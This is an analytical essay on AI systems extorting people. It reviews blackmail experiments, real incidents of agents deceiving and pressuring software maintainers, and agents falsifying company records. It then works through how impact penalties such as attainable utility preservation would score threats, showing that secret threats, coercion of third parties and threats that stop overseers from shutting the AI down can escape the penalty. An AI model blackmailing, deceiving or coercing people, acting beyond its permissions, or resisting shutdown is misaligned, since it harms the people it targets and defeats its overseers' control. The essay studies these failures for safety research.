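Some models from other developers rarely blackmail anyone on these tests, even without Anthropic's methods. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and four versions that the researchers had trained further, and blackmail rates stayed below 3% for all of them. However, the original model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of runs, and this rose to about 24% after training on artificial records of an AI misusing its tools. Removing the harmful actions from those records made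 no meaningful difference. A low blackmail rate therefore doesn't show that a model is safe in other ways, and developers can make a model worse with training data that looks harmless.

### Do written rules prevent coercion?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should behave. Lynch and colleagues quote several rules that bear on extortion. Under Anthropic's document, Claude's constitution, Claude should not deceive or manipulate the people and organisations it works for, and should behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. If Claude believes it should depart from the wishes of those it works for, it should take the most cautious course available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue.

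OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to refuse requests for help with illicit behaviour. It also forbids them to adopt goals of their own, such as acting as an enforcer of the law or morality.

Blackmailing Johnson would violate both documents. Claude would be allowed to object to being replaced, but not to use his affair to prevent it. An OpenAI model that blackmailed him to survive would be pursuing a goal nobody had given it.

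The sales director in the contract example doesn't work for the company that uses the AI, so the rule against manipulating the people Claude works for wouldn't protect her. The rule against extra goals wouldn't help much either, because the AI would be threatening her children in order to complete the task the company had assigned it. She would have to rely on broader rules about harm and illegality.

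A rule also has to change what the model does. In the 2025 study, adding explicit instructions not to harm people made harmful behaviour less common but didn't stop it.

In 2026 Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in simulations. In one, the founder of a failing company asked an AI agent to help him hide a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered the company's records in 13 of 20 runs, even though OpenAI's Model Spec requires it to refuse such requests. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one run, and DeepSeek V4 in all 20. In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which Google hasn't published comparable rules, found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. The demand in this simulation came from the user, and a model that never makes threats for its own purposes might still help someone else make them.

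Claude Opus 4.5 also put pressure on a person without threatening her. It was playing an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic that had published a misleading safety claim. After leadership dismissed its concerns and its attempt to contact outsiders failed, it turned to a hesitant junior researcher. It gave her documents, reminded her what was at stake, and helped her word a message to researchers at other companies. It also warned her about the risk to her career and told her it couldn't make her act. Refusing would have left her no worse off than before, so this was persuasion, not extortion.

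These results don't measure how often models break their rules in ordinary use, because the researchers adjusted the scenes until they found failures. Twenty runs per model are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but too few to rank the models.

Khursheed and colleagues studied what happens when developers teach a model a set of rules and later reward it for breaking them. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can modify. They taught it five rules through documents, examples and rewards, including to avoid harm, be honest and never cheat on an evaluation. They produced three versions. One learned only the rules, a second learned that the rules were binding because its constitution assigned them, and a third learned to justify them by their benefit to America.

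The researchers then ran their modified version of the 2025 tests, without the three passages that encouraged independence. No model blackmailed anyone. Across the original model and the trained versions, 2 of 1,676 samples ended in a simulated killing. It isn't clear how much of these low rates came from the gentler instructions and how much from the model itself.

Teaching the rules didn't reduce harmful behaviour overall. The original model took harmful actions in 2.4% of samples, compared with 6.5% for the version that learned only the rules and 9.6% for the version that learned they were binding. The rate for the version that justified the rules by American interests was 3.7%, which wasn't clearly different from the original. In the published examples, the models forwarded confidential documents to an outsider.

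Next, the researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. The original model gave harmful answers to about 8% of these requests before this training and 82% after 60 rounds of it. The models that had learned the rules changed more slowly, reaching 60% by then, but after 120 rounds they were about as harmful as the original model had become. Reminding them of their rules didn't restore their earlier behaviour. The training also made every model more likely to take harmful actions in the simulated company.

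In 92% of the models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The same was true of only 34% of the original model's harmful answers.

A rule against threats could fail in the same way. An AI might persuade itself that a message to the sales director was only a warning or firm negotiation. It could find plausible excuses by comparing the message to lawful demands like the late-fee notice.

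These findings may differ from Anthropic's partly because the two teams rewarded different behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their training lasted through later rewards for harmless behaviour, while Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the opposite. Khursheed and colleagues also found that giving the model reasons for its rules made little difference, whereas the Anthropic researchers got their best results by teaching reasons. The newer paper covers one small model, with a single training run for each set of rules and deliberately artificial rewards, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's methods fail on larger models. But it suggests that after teaching a rule, developers still need to pay attention to what the rest of the training rewards.

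### Pressure on people outside simulations

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive and pressure a real software developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could solve cybersecurity challenges. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

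In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several online identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

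The agent did this because it was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the permitted limits, which resembles the closed-off options in the Johnson experiment. But in other runs an agent behaved the same way even though it had the information needed to solve the challenge properly, so a lack of alternatives can't be the whole explanation.

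AISI can't say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Nobody had specifically told it not to deceive anyone, and the models were running with their filters switched off, a setup the public can't use. AISI also says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

This case doesn't meet the definition of a threat. The agent backed its demand with deception and social pressure, but in AISI's account it never told the maintainer that he would suffer for refusing. Still, its readiness to change identities matters for extortion, because a bad reputation has much less effect on an agent that can discard its name.

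An earlier case looks more like coercion. In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. According to Willison, the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had rejected the code because its author was an AI.

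In AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh says he believes the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He also says the case raises serious concerns about AI agents carrying out blackmail threats. Lynch and colleagues likewise describe the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

It is harder to establish how much the agent did by itself. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous operator later came forward, called the project a social experiment and said he had been switching between several AI models. It also reports that he apologised to Shambaugh and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before the agent published it. The AI Incident Database lists the underlying language model as unknown.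 404 Media also warns that people have passed off human activity as the work of AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for them. The operator's story may be true, but the case is weaker evidence about AI behaviour than a test in which researchers can inspect every step.

Even if the agent acted alone, the published accounts describe retaliation rather than a threat. The agent attacked Shambaugh after he had rejected the code, and the accounts mention no earlier warning that he would suffer for rejecting it. The post would become part of a threat if the agent had offered to remove it in return for accepting the code, or had warned that more attacks would follow. Retaliation can make later threats unnecessary. If agents regularly attacked people who rejected their work, a maintainer might accept bad code because he knew what had happened to others.

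## What would an impact penalty charge for a threat?

None of the models in the blackmail experiments was under an impact penalty, so we have to work out from the formulas how one would have treated a threat. Two of the best-known measures are relative reachability, which depends on which states of the world the AI could still bring about, and attainable utility preservation (AUP), which depends on how well the AI could achieve a range of goals. Neither counts physical activity, so neither would rate a threat as low impact just because it takes so little, as Wei Dai worried a measure might. Under AUP, a threat that gives the AI lasting power gets a large penalty, but a secret threat with one narrow demand can get a smaller penalty than honest work.

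### Relative reachability

A simple impact measure would penalise an AI for making it hard to return to its baseline world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why this isn't enough. In one of their test environments, a simulated grid of squares, an agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where the box will stay for good, or to one side, where the agent can push it back later. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent can't restore the exact starting position either way, and both choices get the maximum penalty of 1. Similarly, breaking one vase would get the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

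Relative reachability fixes this by counting how many states the action puts out of reach. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent could get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there, and designers can make it fall with every step the journey takes. If s is the state after the action and s′ is the baseline state, the deviation is

d(s; s′) = the average, over all states y, of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

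Only states that the action made harder to reach add to the total. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it now gets a higher penalty than pushing the box aside.

An agent can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the weighted penalty, but it will walk around a vase when crossing a room, because knocking the vase over would save only a few steps.

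Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with a baseline of doing nothing from that moment on. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks only when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt, they project what would happen after the action and after inaction if the agent then did nothing, and compare the two projections at every later step.

This affects the penalty for the message to the sales director. If the AI has set up a program that will hurt her children on Friday unless someone cancels it, the forecast includes the harm. If the AI plans to hurt them itself, the penalty for the message doesn't include the harm, because the forecast is of a future in which the AI does nothing after sending it. Hurting the children would be a separate action with its own penalty.

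Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe everything in a small world, so there are 1,024 possible states. Suppose also that the AI could reach all of them if it did nothing, and that the number of steps to each one doesn't matter. An action that permanently settles one fact puts half the states out of reach, so its deviation is 0.5, whether the fact is that a vase is broken or that a child is dead. If the AI hurts a child who then recovers completely, it can still reach every state, so the deviation is 0.

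A more realistic description of the world would change these numbers. A living child can do far more than a vase can, so her death would rule out more states. She would also remember being hurt, and nobody could undo that. But the director would remember an honest sales call too, and the measure doesn't account for which memory is worse. It penalises permanent changes whether or not they hurt anyone, and it adds little or no penalty for suffering that leaves no permanent trace.

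### Attainable utility preservation

Turner set out AUP in his 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He defined impact as change in the ability to achieve goals. For each auxiliary goal u, the AI estimates Q(u, a), the best score it could expect on that goal after taking action a if it then did everything it could to achieve u. Turner compares this to the difference between how many dollars he has and how many more he could get within a year if he acted optimally. The penalty is

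Penalty(a) = the weighted sum, over all auxiliary goals u, of |Q(u, nothing) − Q(u, a)|

The vertical bars mean that AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner includes both because an AI can have a dangerous effect either by using up resources that other goals would need, which lowers its attainable utilities, or by gaining power, which raises them.

Krakovna and colleagues describe AUP as a generalisation of relative reachability under certain conditions. If there is one auxiliary goal for being in each state of the world, the two measure much the same thing. They still differ because relative reachability, as originally defined, penalises only losses.

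The raw penalty means little by itself, so Turner needed a unit. He imagines a device that makes one paperclip when the AI sends it a signal. The penalty for sending that signal is the impact unit, and the designer decides how many of these units the AI may use. That number, N, is the AI's impact budget. The AI then scores each action as

score = task utility − Penalty(a) / (N × impact unit)

and adds up the penalties for all the steps in a plan. Task utility runs from 0 to 1. The fraction is the scaled penalty, and if it is more than 1, even a perfect result on the task leaves the AI with a score below zero. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero and so can't score below zero. The AI will therefore never take an action whose scaled penalty is more than 1.

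Turner's paint-bucket example shows the calculation. An agent whose task is to get a square painted can do nothing, knock over a bucket, which paints the square, or walk through a one-way door into a closet. The penalty uses four equally weighted auxiliary goals: a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it. Knocking over the bucket makes only the unpainted square impossible, so the penalty is 1/4. Turner sets N at 1 and the impact unit at 0.5, so the scaled penalty is 1/2 and the score is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Entering the closet makes two goals impossible, painting the square and being outside, and does nothing for the task, so it scores −1. The agent knocks over the bucket and then stays where it is.

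Turner also proved that an AI can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal. Suppose an action makes the AI more likely to observe something that scores well on its task. The same observation always scores well on some other goal, so the AI also becomes better at achieving that goal. If the auxiliary goals include every goal that a computer could evaluate, as in the full theoretical version of AUP, every useful action is penalized. A threat that helps the AI get its contract would therefore receive some penalty, but the proof doesn't establish how large it is or whether it grows with the harm.

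### Results in small worlds

Turner first tested AUP in seven gridworlds, including ones with a vase the agent might break, a dog it might run over, and a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry person, where a badly designed penalty can lead the agent to take the food away. In the last world, the agent had to let people switch it off. An agent that could plan ahead did well, but a version that learned by trial and error had trouble with the dog and the off-switch because it could compare the effects of waiting for only one step. Turner reports the criticism that this was like proving a system's intelligence by showing that it could learn tic-tac-toe, but he still thought the results supported the basic idea.

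Krakovna and colleagues also used gridworlds to compare different baselines and measures. When the baseline was doing nothing instead of the last action, both relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure avoided the bad incentives they were testing for. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that AUP agents behaved conservatively and still did their tasks even when the auxiliary goals were random, and so unrelated to what the designers wanted.

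It wasn't clear that the methods would work in anything larger than a tiny gridworld. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a more complicated test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The paper said that both measures needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. Using just one random auxiliary goal, their agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

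We can learn little about threats from these older experiments, because the agents had no way to make demands of anyone or to influence anyone by breaking things. More recently, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP's formula to restrain language-model agents, replacing the attainable utilities with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models. They list three limitations of AUP. It requires the AI to work out how well it could do on every auxiliary goal, gives designers no principled way to choose the penalty's weight, and doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the AI will do something bad.

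### The contract threat with four auxiliary goals

A made-up example, with numbers that don't come from Turner, shows how AUP might treat extortion. Suppose the AI that has to secure the parts contract has four equally weighted auxiliary goals: saving money, finishing other projects early, building machines and tidying an archive. If it does nothing, it could achieve each to a level of 0.5.

| What the AI does | Attainable utility on the four goals | Penalty |
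|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Negotiates honestly for months | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Makes a narrow threat that stays secret | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Makes the same threat with a 30% chance of being shut down for it | 0.35, 0.35, 0.42, 0.35 | 0.1325 |
| Makes a threat that gives it lasting leverage | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.3 |

Honest negotiation uses up money and time, so the first two values each fall by 0.1. The parts make it easier to build machines, so the third rises by 0.1. The penalty is the average size of the changes across all four values, 0.3 / 4 = 0.075. The secret threat brings in the same parts but uses up almost nothing, so only the third value changes and the penalty is 0.1 / 4 = 0.025, a third of the penalty for honest negotiation.

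An AI that has been shut down can't achieve anything, so a 30% chance of shutdown lowers every value by 30%. That makes the penalty for the threat much larger than the penalty for honest work. The two penalties are equal when the chance of shutdown is about 19%, and below that AUP still penalises the threat less than honest work.

The table doesn't include the children's suffering. Making the threatened harm ten times larger wouldn't change any of these penalties, unless it changed how people responded. If the director refused and the AI did hurt the children, hurting them would be a separate action with its own penalty, but it would hardly affect the AI's ability to save money or build machines.

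The budget also affects which option the AI chooses. Suppose the AI's objective counts only whether the director signs, and she signs 90% of the time after honest negotiation and 80% of the time after a threat. Without a penalty, the AI would negotiate honestly. But if the budget multiplied by the impact unit is 0.1, honest negotiation scores 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15 and the secret threat scores 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55, so the penalty leads the AI to make the threat.

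A larger budget would put honest work ahead again. If the product of the budget and the impact unit were 1, honest work would score 0.825 and the threat 0.775. The two score equally when the product is 0.5, and the threat scores higher below that. Honest work isn't worth doing when the product is below about 0.083, but the threat is worthwhile down to about 0.031.

This poses a problem for Turner's proposed way of setting the budget. He suggested starting with a very small N and raising it slowly until the AI became useful, so that its impact would never surprise anyone. In this example, the AI would first become useful by threatening someone. If the threat stayed secret, the designers would see only a signed contract and might conclude that they had found the right budget.

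The ranking doesn't depend on the paperclip device. In the later published version of AUP, as Overman and Bayati describe it, designers can divide the penalty by the AI's total attainable utility after doing nothing. This changes the size of the penalties but not their ratios, because the divisor is the same for every action available at that moment. If the penalty for a threat was a third of the penalty for honest work before the division, it is still a third afterward.

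The ranking depends on the values in the table, which could be wrong in either direction. A very capable AI might negotiate the contract in an afternoon. If that lowered the first two values by only 0.01 each, honest work would have a penalty of 0.03, hardly more than the threat. But AUP adds up the change from every step, and changes in opposite directions don't cancel. A long negotiation in which the AI spends money, gets some back and spends it again would accumulate penalties that the table leaves out, while the threat takes a single message.

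### Where restrained ambition and penalised power help

Turner expected AUP to discourage extortion partly because it restrains the AI's ambitions and penalises any power the AI gains. Both reasons hold for some threats.

The penalty on power works well against an AI that wants general leverage. The last row of the table could describe an AI that has obtained the director's passwords or made her agree to do whatever it asks from now on. That would help with almost any goal, so all four values rise and the penalty is twelve times the penalty for the narrow threat. If the budget multiplied by the impact unit is 0.1, the scaled penalty is 3, and the AI will never make the threat. AUP would also heavily penalise the AI that threatens an engineer called Bob to get access to the internet, because access would help it with nearly everything.

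AUP would also heavily penalize blackmail in the scenario that produced so much of it in 2025. Kyle Johnson was about to wipe the AI, so if it did nothing, its attainable utility on every goal would be 0. Suppose blackmail had an 80% chance of saving the AI and would leave it with an attainable utility of 0.5 on each goal. Its expected attainable utility would rise from 0 to 0.4 on all four goals, giving a penalty of 0.4, larger than any in the table. The models in that experiment didn't calculate attainable utilities, so this example doesn't predict their behavior, but it suggests that AUP is strongest against threats meant to keep the AI running.

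Relative reachability in its original form counts only losses, so it wouldn't help in either case. Under that rule, honest work in the table would have a penalty of 0.05, while the secret threat and the threat that brings lasting leverage would both have a penalty of 0. *Towards a New Impact Measure* similarly objects that relative reachability doesn't seem to stop an AI from acquiring power. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers could choose to count gains as well.

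But AUP's penalty on power has a gap too. Attainable utility is what the AI could achieve if it tried, including by threatening people. If an AI already knows where the director's children are and could frighten her into signing, the baseline includes that ability whether or not the AI uses it. Sending her a threat may therefore change the AI's attainable utilities very little. AUP would penalise kidnapping the children, because holding hostages would give the AI new power. It might not penalise an AI that comes across a damaging secret while reading the emails it was told to read, because the AI would have learned the secret even if it had done nothing else.

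One could reply on Turner's behalf that no successful threat is narrow, because once the director has given in, the AI knows that she gives in to threats and could go back to her for something else. This probably adds something to the penalty, but not much if the AI could already predict her reaction, and a capable AI would choose a target whose reaction it could predict.

Restrained ambition has similar limits. A small budget would stop the AI from demanding a billion dollars or control of the supplier, since either would greatly change what it could do, but it wouldn't stop the AI from demanding one signature. Turner answered Dai's point about physical activity by saying that AUP measures how far the AI's attainable utilities move, not how similar two situations look. He was right that physically tiny actions can bring large penalties under AUP. Typing a password that opens a company's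 bank account, for example, could bring a huge one. But the secret threat in the table takes little physical activity and also moves the AI's attainable utilities only a little.

Turner also said that he was "broadly suspicious" of the idea that AUP agents would choose plans with extremely offensive parts. The formula offers limited support for that suspicion, because cruelty raises the penalty only when it changes what the AI can do, for example when people find out and switch the AI off.

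*Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes an extra check called "intent verification", which gives a prohibitive penalty to any action that doesn't improve the AI's chances at its own task. Turner was worried that an AI would take pointless actions just to reduce its impact penalty, for instance by delaying its impact until the penalty no longer counted. The check also helps against extortion, even though it allows the threat itself, which makes the director more likely to sign. It would penalize hurting her children after a final refusal, because by then that can't get the AI its contract. If the director knew that the AI was under this rule, she would have good reason to refuse.

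The AI could get around the rule by acting earlier. Setting up a program that automatically hurts the children unless she signs would make the threat more believable, which improves the AI's chances, so it would pass the check. Hurting one child in advance to show that the threat is serious would pass for the same reason. The check therefore rules out pointless cruelty after the threat has failed, but it might push an AI towards cruelty beforehand. The threat would also frighten a director who had never heard of intent verification just as much as before.

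### The AI's abilities as a stand-in for ours

AUP is meant to protect people, but its formula includes only the AI's ability to achieve goals. Turner wrote that one might want to measure how well humanity can achieve its goals, but that this would be complicated and that using the AI's own attainable utilities gave better behaviour. This approach assumes that the AI's ability to achieve goals roughly rises and falls with ours.

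The assumption is reasonable when people and the AI depend on the same resources. If the AI turns the whole planet into paperclips, it uses up energy that neither it nor anyone else can get back. If it takes control of a power grid, its abilities rise and ours fall. The penalty is large in both cases, and the AI can calculate it without knowing anything about human values.

Turner's theory was that this should work for advanced AI because power helps with all of the auxiliary goals, so their content might hardly matter. He later conjectured that badly chosen goals lead to catastrophe mainly because they give an AI reasons to seek power. If he is right, preventing an AI from gaining power would prevent most catastrophes without anyone having to specify what people value.

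But the theory also explains why AUP is so insensitive to suffering. A frightened mother who can't sleep, or a child in hospital, has lost much of her ability to live the life she wants, but the AI's power is the same as before, so its attainable utilities are too. The same is true whenever the AI hurts someone whose welfare doesn't affect its own prospects, as is often the case with a hostage.

Suppose the designer tries to fix this by adding a fifth auxiliary goal, that the director's children are safe and well. Threatening to hurt them would still add nothing to the penalty as long as the AI could withdraw the threat, because it would be just as able to keep them safe as it was before sending the message. The penalty would rise if the AI handed the job of hurting them to a program that nobody could stop, because the AI would then be less able to keep them safe.

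Even if the AI did hurt the children, the fifth goal would capture only part of the harm. AUP scores each goal from the end of the AI's plan onwards, so the score mostly excludes what the AI did earlier. The penalty would therefore depend on the best wellbeing the AI could achieve for the children afterwards. The AI's attainable utility on that goal would fall to zero if they died, but might hardly change if they recovered from a week of terror.

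The full theoretical version includes every goal that a computer could evaluate, including goals about the children. But each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its weight, so a goal that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much. Describing two particular children and what it means for them to be well would take many bits, so such goals would contribute almost nothing. A designer could increase their weight by hand, but would then be deciding whose welfare matters, and the measure would no longer be value-neutral. Penalties that count other people's welfare directly give up that neutrality on purpose.

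### Suffering inside the AI's computation

AUP would assign zero penalty to mindcrime, the suffering of minds that an AI simulates in its own reasoning. Its formalism includes only the actions the AI takes in the world and the observations it receives, so it leaves out the AI's thinking.

Turner's view that this is a separate problem makes sense when the suffering is a by-product, but less sense when the AI uses it for extortion. Suppose the AI creates a thousand simulated people, torments some of them, and tells the director that it will continue until she signs. Only the message counts as an action, so the penalty might be the same 0.025 as before, even though the AI has caused suffering in advance and on a much larger scale. If simulated people can suffer, AUP gives the AI no reason to prefer threats that spare them.

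An AI that needed more computers for its simulations would have to rent or seize them. AUP would penalise either action because of the money the AI spent or the computing power it gained. The penalty would be the same if the AI used the computers to forecast the weather instead.

A formal model that placed the AI inside the world might do somewhat better. Turner speculated that in such a model an AI would have to count the energy it uses for thinking. This could discourage very large simulations. But it would give the AI a reason to run its simulations efficiently, not a reason to avoid causing suffering in them. A small amount of computation might also be enough to make a threat frightening.

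### Making someone else do it

An extorting AI can make its target carry out the harmful part of a plan. For example, it might force the director to sabotage a rival supplier's machines and never touch them itself. If an impact measure counted only what the AI does directly, the AI could avoid a penalty for the sabotage this way.

Turner struggled with this before he came up with AUP. A measure that penalises every change, whoever causes it, leads to what he calls clinginess, where the AI tries to stop other people from changing things. If the measure ignores what other people do, the result is scapegoating, where the AI gets them to make the changes it would be penalised for making itself. For a time he took this as strong evidence that no simple idea lay behind impact.

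AUP avoids the dilemma because its penalty doesn't depend on who is responsible. It compares what the AI could achieve after acting with what it could achieve after doing nothing, including any difference that comes about through another person. If the AI sends the director a threat and predicts that she will wreck the rival's machines, their loss counts as much as if the AI had sent a robot to wreck them. Turner concluded that AUP clearly gives an AI no incentive to scapegoat. He made the same point about an AI that builds another AI to act for it, since creating a powerful successor has roughly the same impact as being one.

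He is right that using a human doesn't in itself reduce the AI's penalty. But to wreck the machines itself, the AI would first have to acquire a robot and a way into the factory, and AUP would penalise it for getting them because both would be useful for other goals. The director may already have a key and a reason to visit, so by coercing her, the AI gets the result without gaining any lasting ability of its own. AUP's penalty on power works well against general leverage, but it can make the penalty for coercing a person lower than the penalty for using a machine.

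The AI also has to predict what the director will do. If it underestimates how far she will go to protect her children, it will underestimate the penalty. Even with a perfect forecast, the penalty would count only how the sabotage affects the AI's own goals. It would leave out her children's suffering and what she suffers from being forced to commit a crime.

### Would a trained AI follow the formula?

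All of these calculations assume an AI that scores each action and picks the one with the highest score. Turner now thinks this is the wrong way to understand AI systems trained by reward. In a note he later added to *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he warns that the post treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he calls a misconception. He writes that in many cases a reward works more like a setting for how strongly the AI should learn from a particular example. It shapes the AI's habits, but the AI doesn't necessarily end up wanting reward.

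Subtracting an impact penalty during training might therefore produce an AI that has learned to be cautious in situations like those it was trained on, rather than one that tries to keep its penalty low. Such an AI might never think of threatening anyone, even when a secret threat would score best, because it had never benefited from a threat in training. But if an AI happened to try threats during training and they got high scores, the penalty would have helped to reinforce extortion.

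In the original post, Turner wrote that he didn't claim AUP was already safe for artificial general intelligence (an AI that can do most of what people can), but that he saw good reason to hope it could become so. His note doesn't change the arithmetic for an AI that really does plan by maximising a penalised score. We can't use the formula to predict whether an AI trained by reward will make threats, so designers would have to test the AI in situations where a threat would work.

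## Would the risk of being found out and shut down stop it?

AUP takes almost no account of suffering, but it penalises anything that changes the AI's chance of being shut down. If the people who run the AI found out that it had threatened someone's children, they would probably shut it down. Turner relied on this deterrent when he answered Wei Dai in 2018. It works well when the people who can shut the AI down are likely to hear of the threat. It is much weaker when victims stay silent or when the AI has arranged the harm in advance, and it can vanish if designers make the AI indifferent to shutdown.

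### The approval incentive

Shutdown leaves an AI unable to achieve any goal, so even a moderate chance of it brought a large penalty in the contract example.

Turner wanted the overseers to strengthen this effect by promising to leave the AI running until the end of an "epoch", a long planning period that might last 100 years. They would shut it down early only if they saw it behave badly or it signalled that a built-in failsafe had come on. He expected such an AI to do small, bad things only if it was practically sure nobody would find out. He called this an approval incentive and speculated that it would give the AI a limited awareness of human values.

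AUP's main appeal as a safeguard against extortion is that the AI takes the risk of being shut down into account. The formula doesn't include the sales director's fear or her children's pain, but both affect how the overseers react. A crueller threat makes them more likely to shut the AI down, which raises the penalty. The designers therefore don't have to write down what people value, as long as the AI can predict what would make people switch it off.

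The penalty also applies when the AI makes shutdown less likely. In Turner's example, an AI stands in a row of three squares, and a human can switch it off unless it disables the switch first. It has three equally weighted auxiliary goals: to be in the left, middle or right square. The AI thinks there is a 95% chance that the human will switch it off. In those cases, doing nothing leaves each goal at 0, while disabling the switch raises each to 1, so

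penalty for disabling the switch = 0.95 × (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.95

Turner sets the impact budget at 1 and the impact unit at 0.5, so disabling the off switch has a scaled penalty of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. An AUP agent never takes an action whose scaled penalty is more than 1, so it leaves the switch alone, even if it can't finish its task once it is off. Switching itself off has a scaled penalty of only 0.1, because it gives up a 5% chance of staying on. If the AI first thought shutdown unlikely and then saw the human preparing for it, it would compare its options with this new expectation, and disabling the switch would again get a penalty far above the limit.

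Frightening the human into leaving the switch alone is another way to disable it, so AUP would penalise that heavily, as it would have penalised the blackmail of the executive in tests.

### Can extortion stay secret?

An AI can't extort people without telling them about the threat, whereas it could steal money without the owner noticing. Turner used this difference to answer Dai. He assumed the AI would be extorting "us", the people who could shut it down. He argued that because we would know about the threat, the AI would expect a large penalty and wouldn't make the threat.

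He was right that every threat creates at least one witness with a grievance. But that witness deters the AI only if several other things are true:

- The target can shut the AI down, or tells someone who can.
- The people she tells believe her and work out which AI made the threat.
- They shut it down, and wouldn't have done so anyway.
- The AI predicts all of this correctly.
- The penalty for a higher chance of shutdown outweighs what the AI saves by avoiding honest work.
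- The AI really does choose its actions by their penalised scores, which Turner himself came to doubt for AI systems trained by reward.

Turner thought the AI would have to be extremely sure of keeping the secret. In the contract example, how sure it has to be depends on the budget. If the budget multiplied by the impact unit is 0.1, the threat scores higher than honest work as long as the chance of shutdown is below about 17%. If the product is 0.05, honest work is no longer worthwhile, and the AI makes the threat only if that chance is below about 7%. At 0.035, the limit is about 1%. So Turner is right about an AI with a very small budget, but one with a somewhat larger budget might accept a risk of about 17%.

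Dai first replied that the AI might extort a different group of people and force them to keep the extortion secret from anyone who could turn it off. The sales director fits this description because she works for another company and can't turn the AI off herself. The chance of shutdown is therefore the chance that she tells the overseers multiplied by the chance that they then act on what she says.

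A demand for silence is harder to enforce than a demand for a signature. The victim has to sign only once, and the AI can see whether she has. But she has to stay silent for years, so the threat has to keep frightening her long after she signs. If she tells one person she trusts, the AI may not find out until someone shuts it down.

But human victims often stay silent. Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) covers an operation in which FBI agents got inside the network of Hive, a gang that locked organisations' files and demanded ransoms. This let the agents compare the gang's victims with the reports police had received. The FBI's director estimated that only 20% of the victims had reported a problem during the seven-month operation. Most of the victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical organisations, which one might expect to report more readily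 than a frightened individual. ITPro's *Ransomware attacks are rising* suggests that companies may pay quietly to avoid bad publicity.

Mexico's national statistics institute found an even higher rate in its survey of crime victims, estimating that 93.2% of crimes in 2024 either went unreported or didn't lead the authorities to open a case file (INEGI, 2025). That figure includes many crimes much less serious than a threat to someone's children, and it doesn't separate victims' silence from officials' inaction. But the deterrent on an AI can fail in both ways too, since victims might not report a threat, or the overseers might hear of it and do nothing.

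In the contract example with a product of 0.1, a reporting rate of 20% would be just enough to deter the AI if the overseers always shut it down after a report. Honest work would score 0.15 and the threat would score 0. If the overseers acted on only half of the reports, the chance of shutdown would be 10% and the threat would score about 0.33, so the AI would make it. Nobody knows how often people would report threats from an AI, or how often its overseers would believe them, but rates like those for human extortion wouldn't reliably deter it.

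Silence protects an AI that makes one threat much better than an AI that makes many. If each target has a 20% chance of telling the overseers, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten targets will tell them is 89%. Hive had many victims, and although most kept quiet, the FBI still got inside the gang's systems, gave hundreds of victims the keys to unlock their files, and eventually shut down some of its main infrastructure.

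### Threatening the overseers

Dai also suggested that the AI might extort the overseers themselves and forbid them to turn it off "until we were going to turn it off anyway". In the off-switch example, AUP penalises an AI for delaying its own shutdown, but under this demand the AI would run for exactly as long as it would have without the threat. If the overseers obeyed, its chance of shutdown at each moment would be unchanged, so the approval incentive would add nothing to the penalty.

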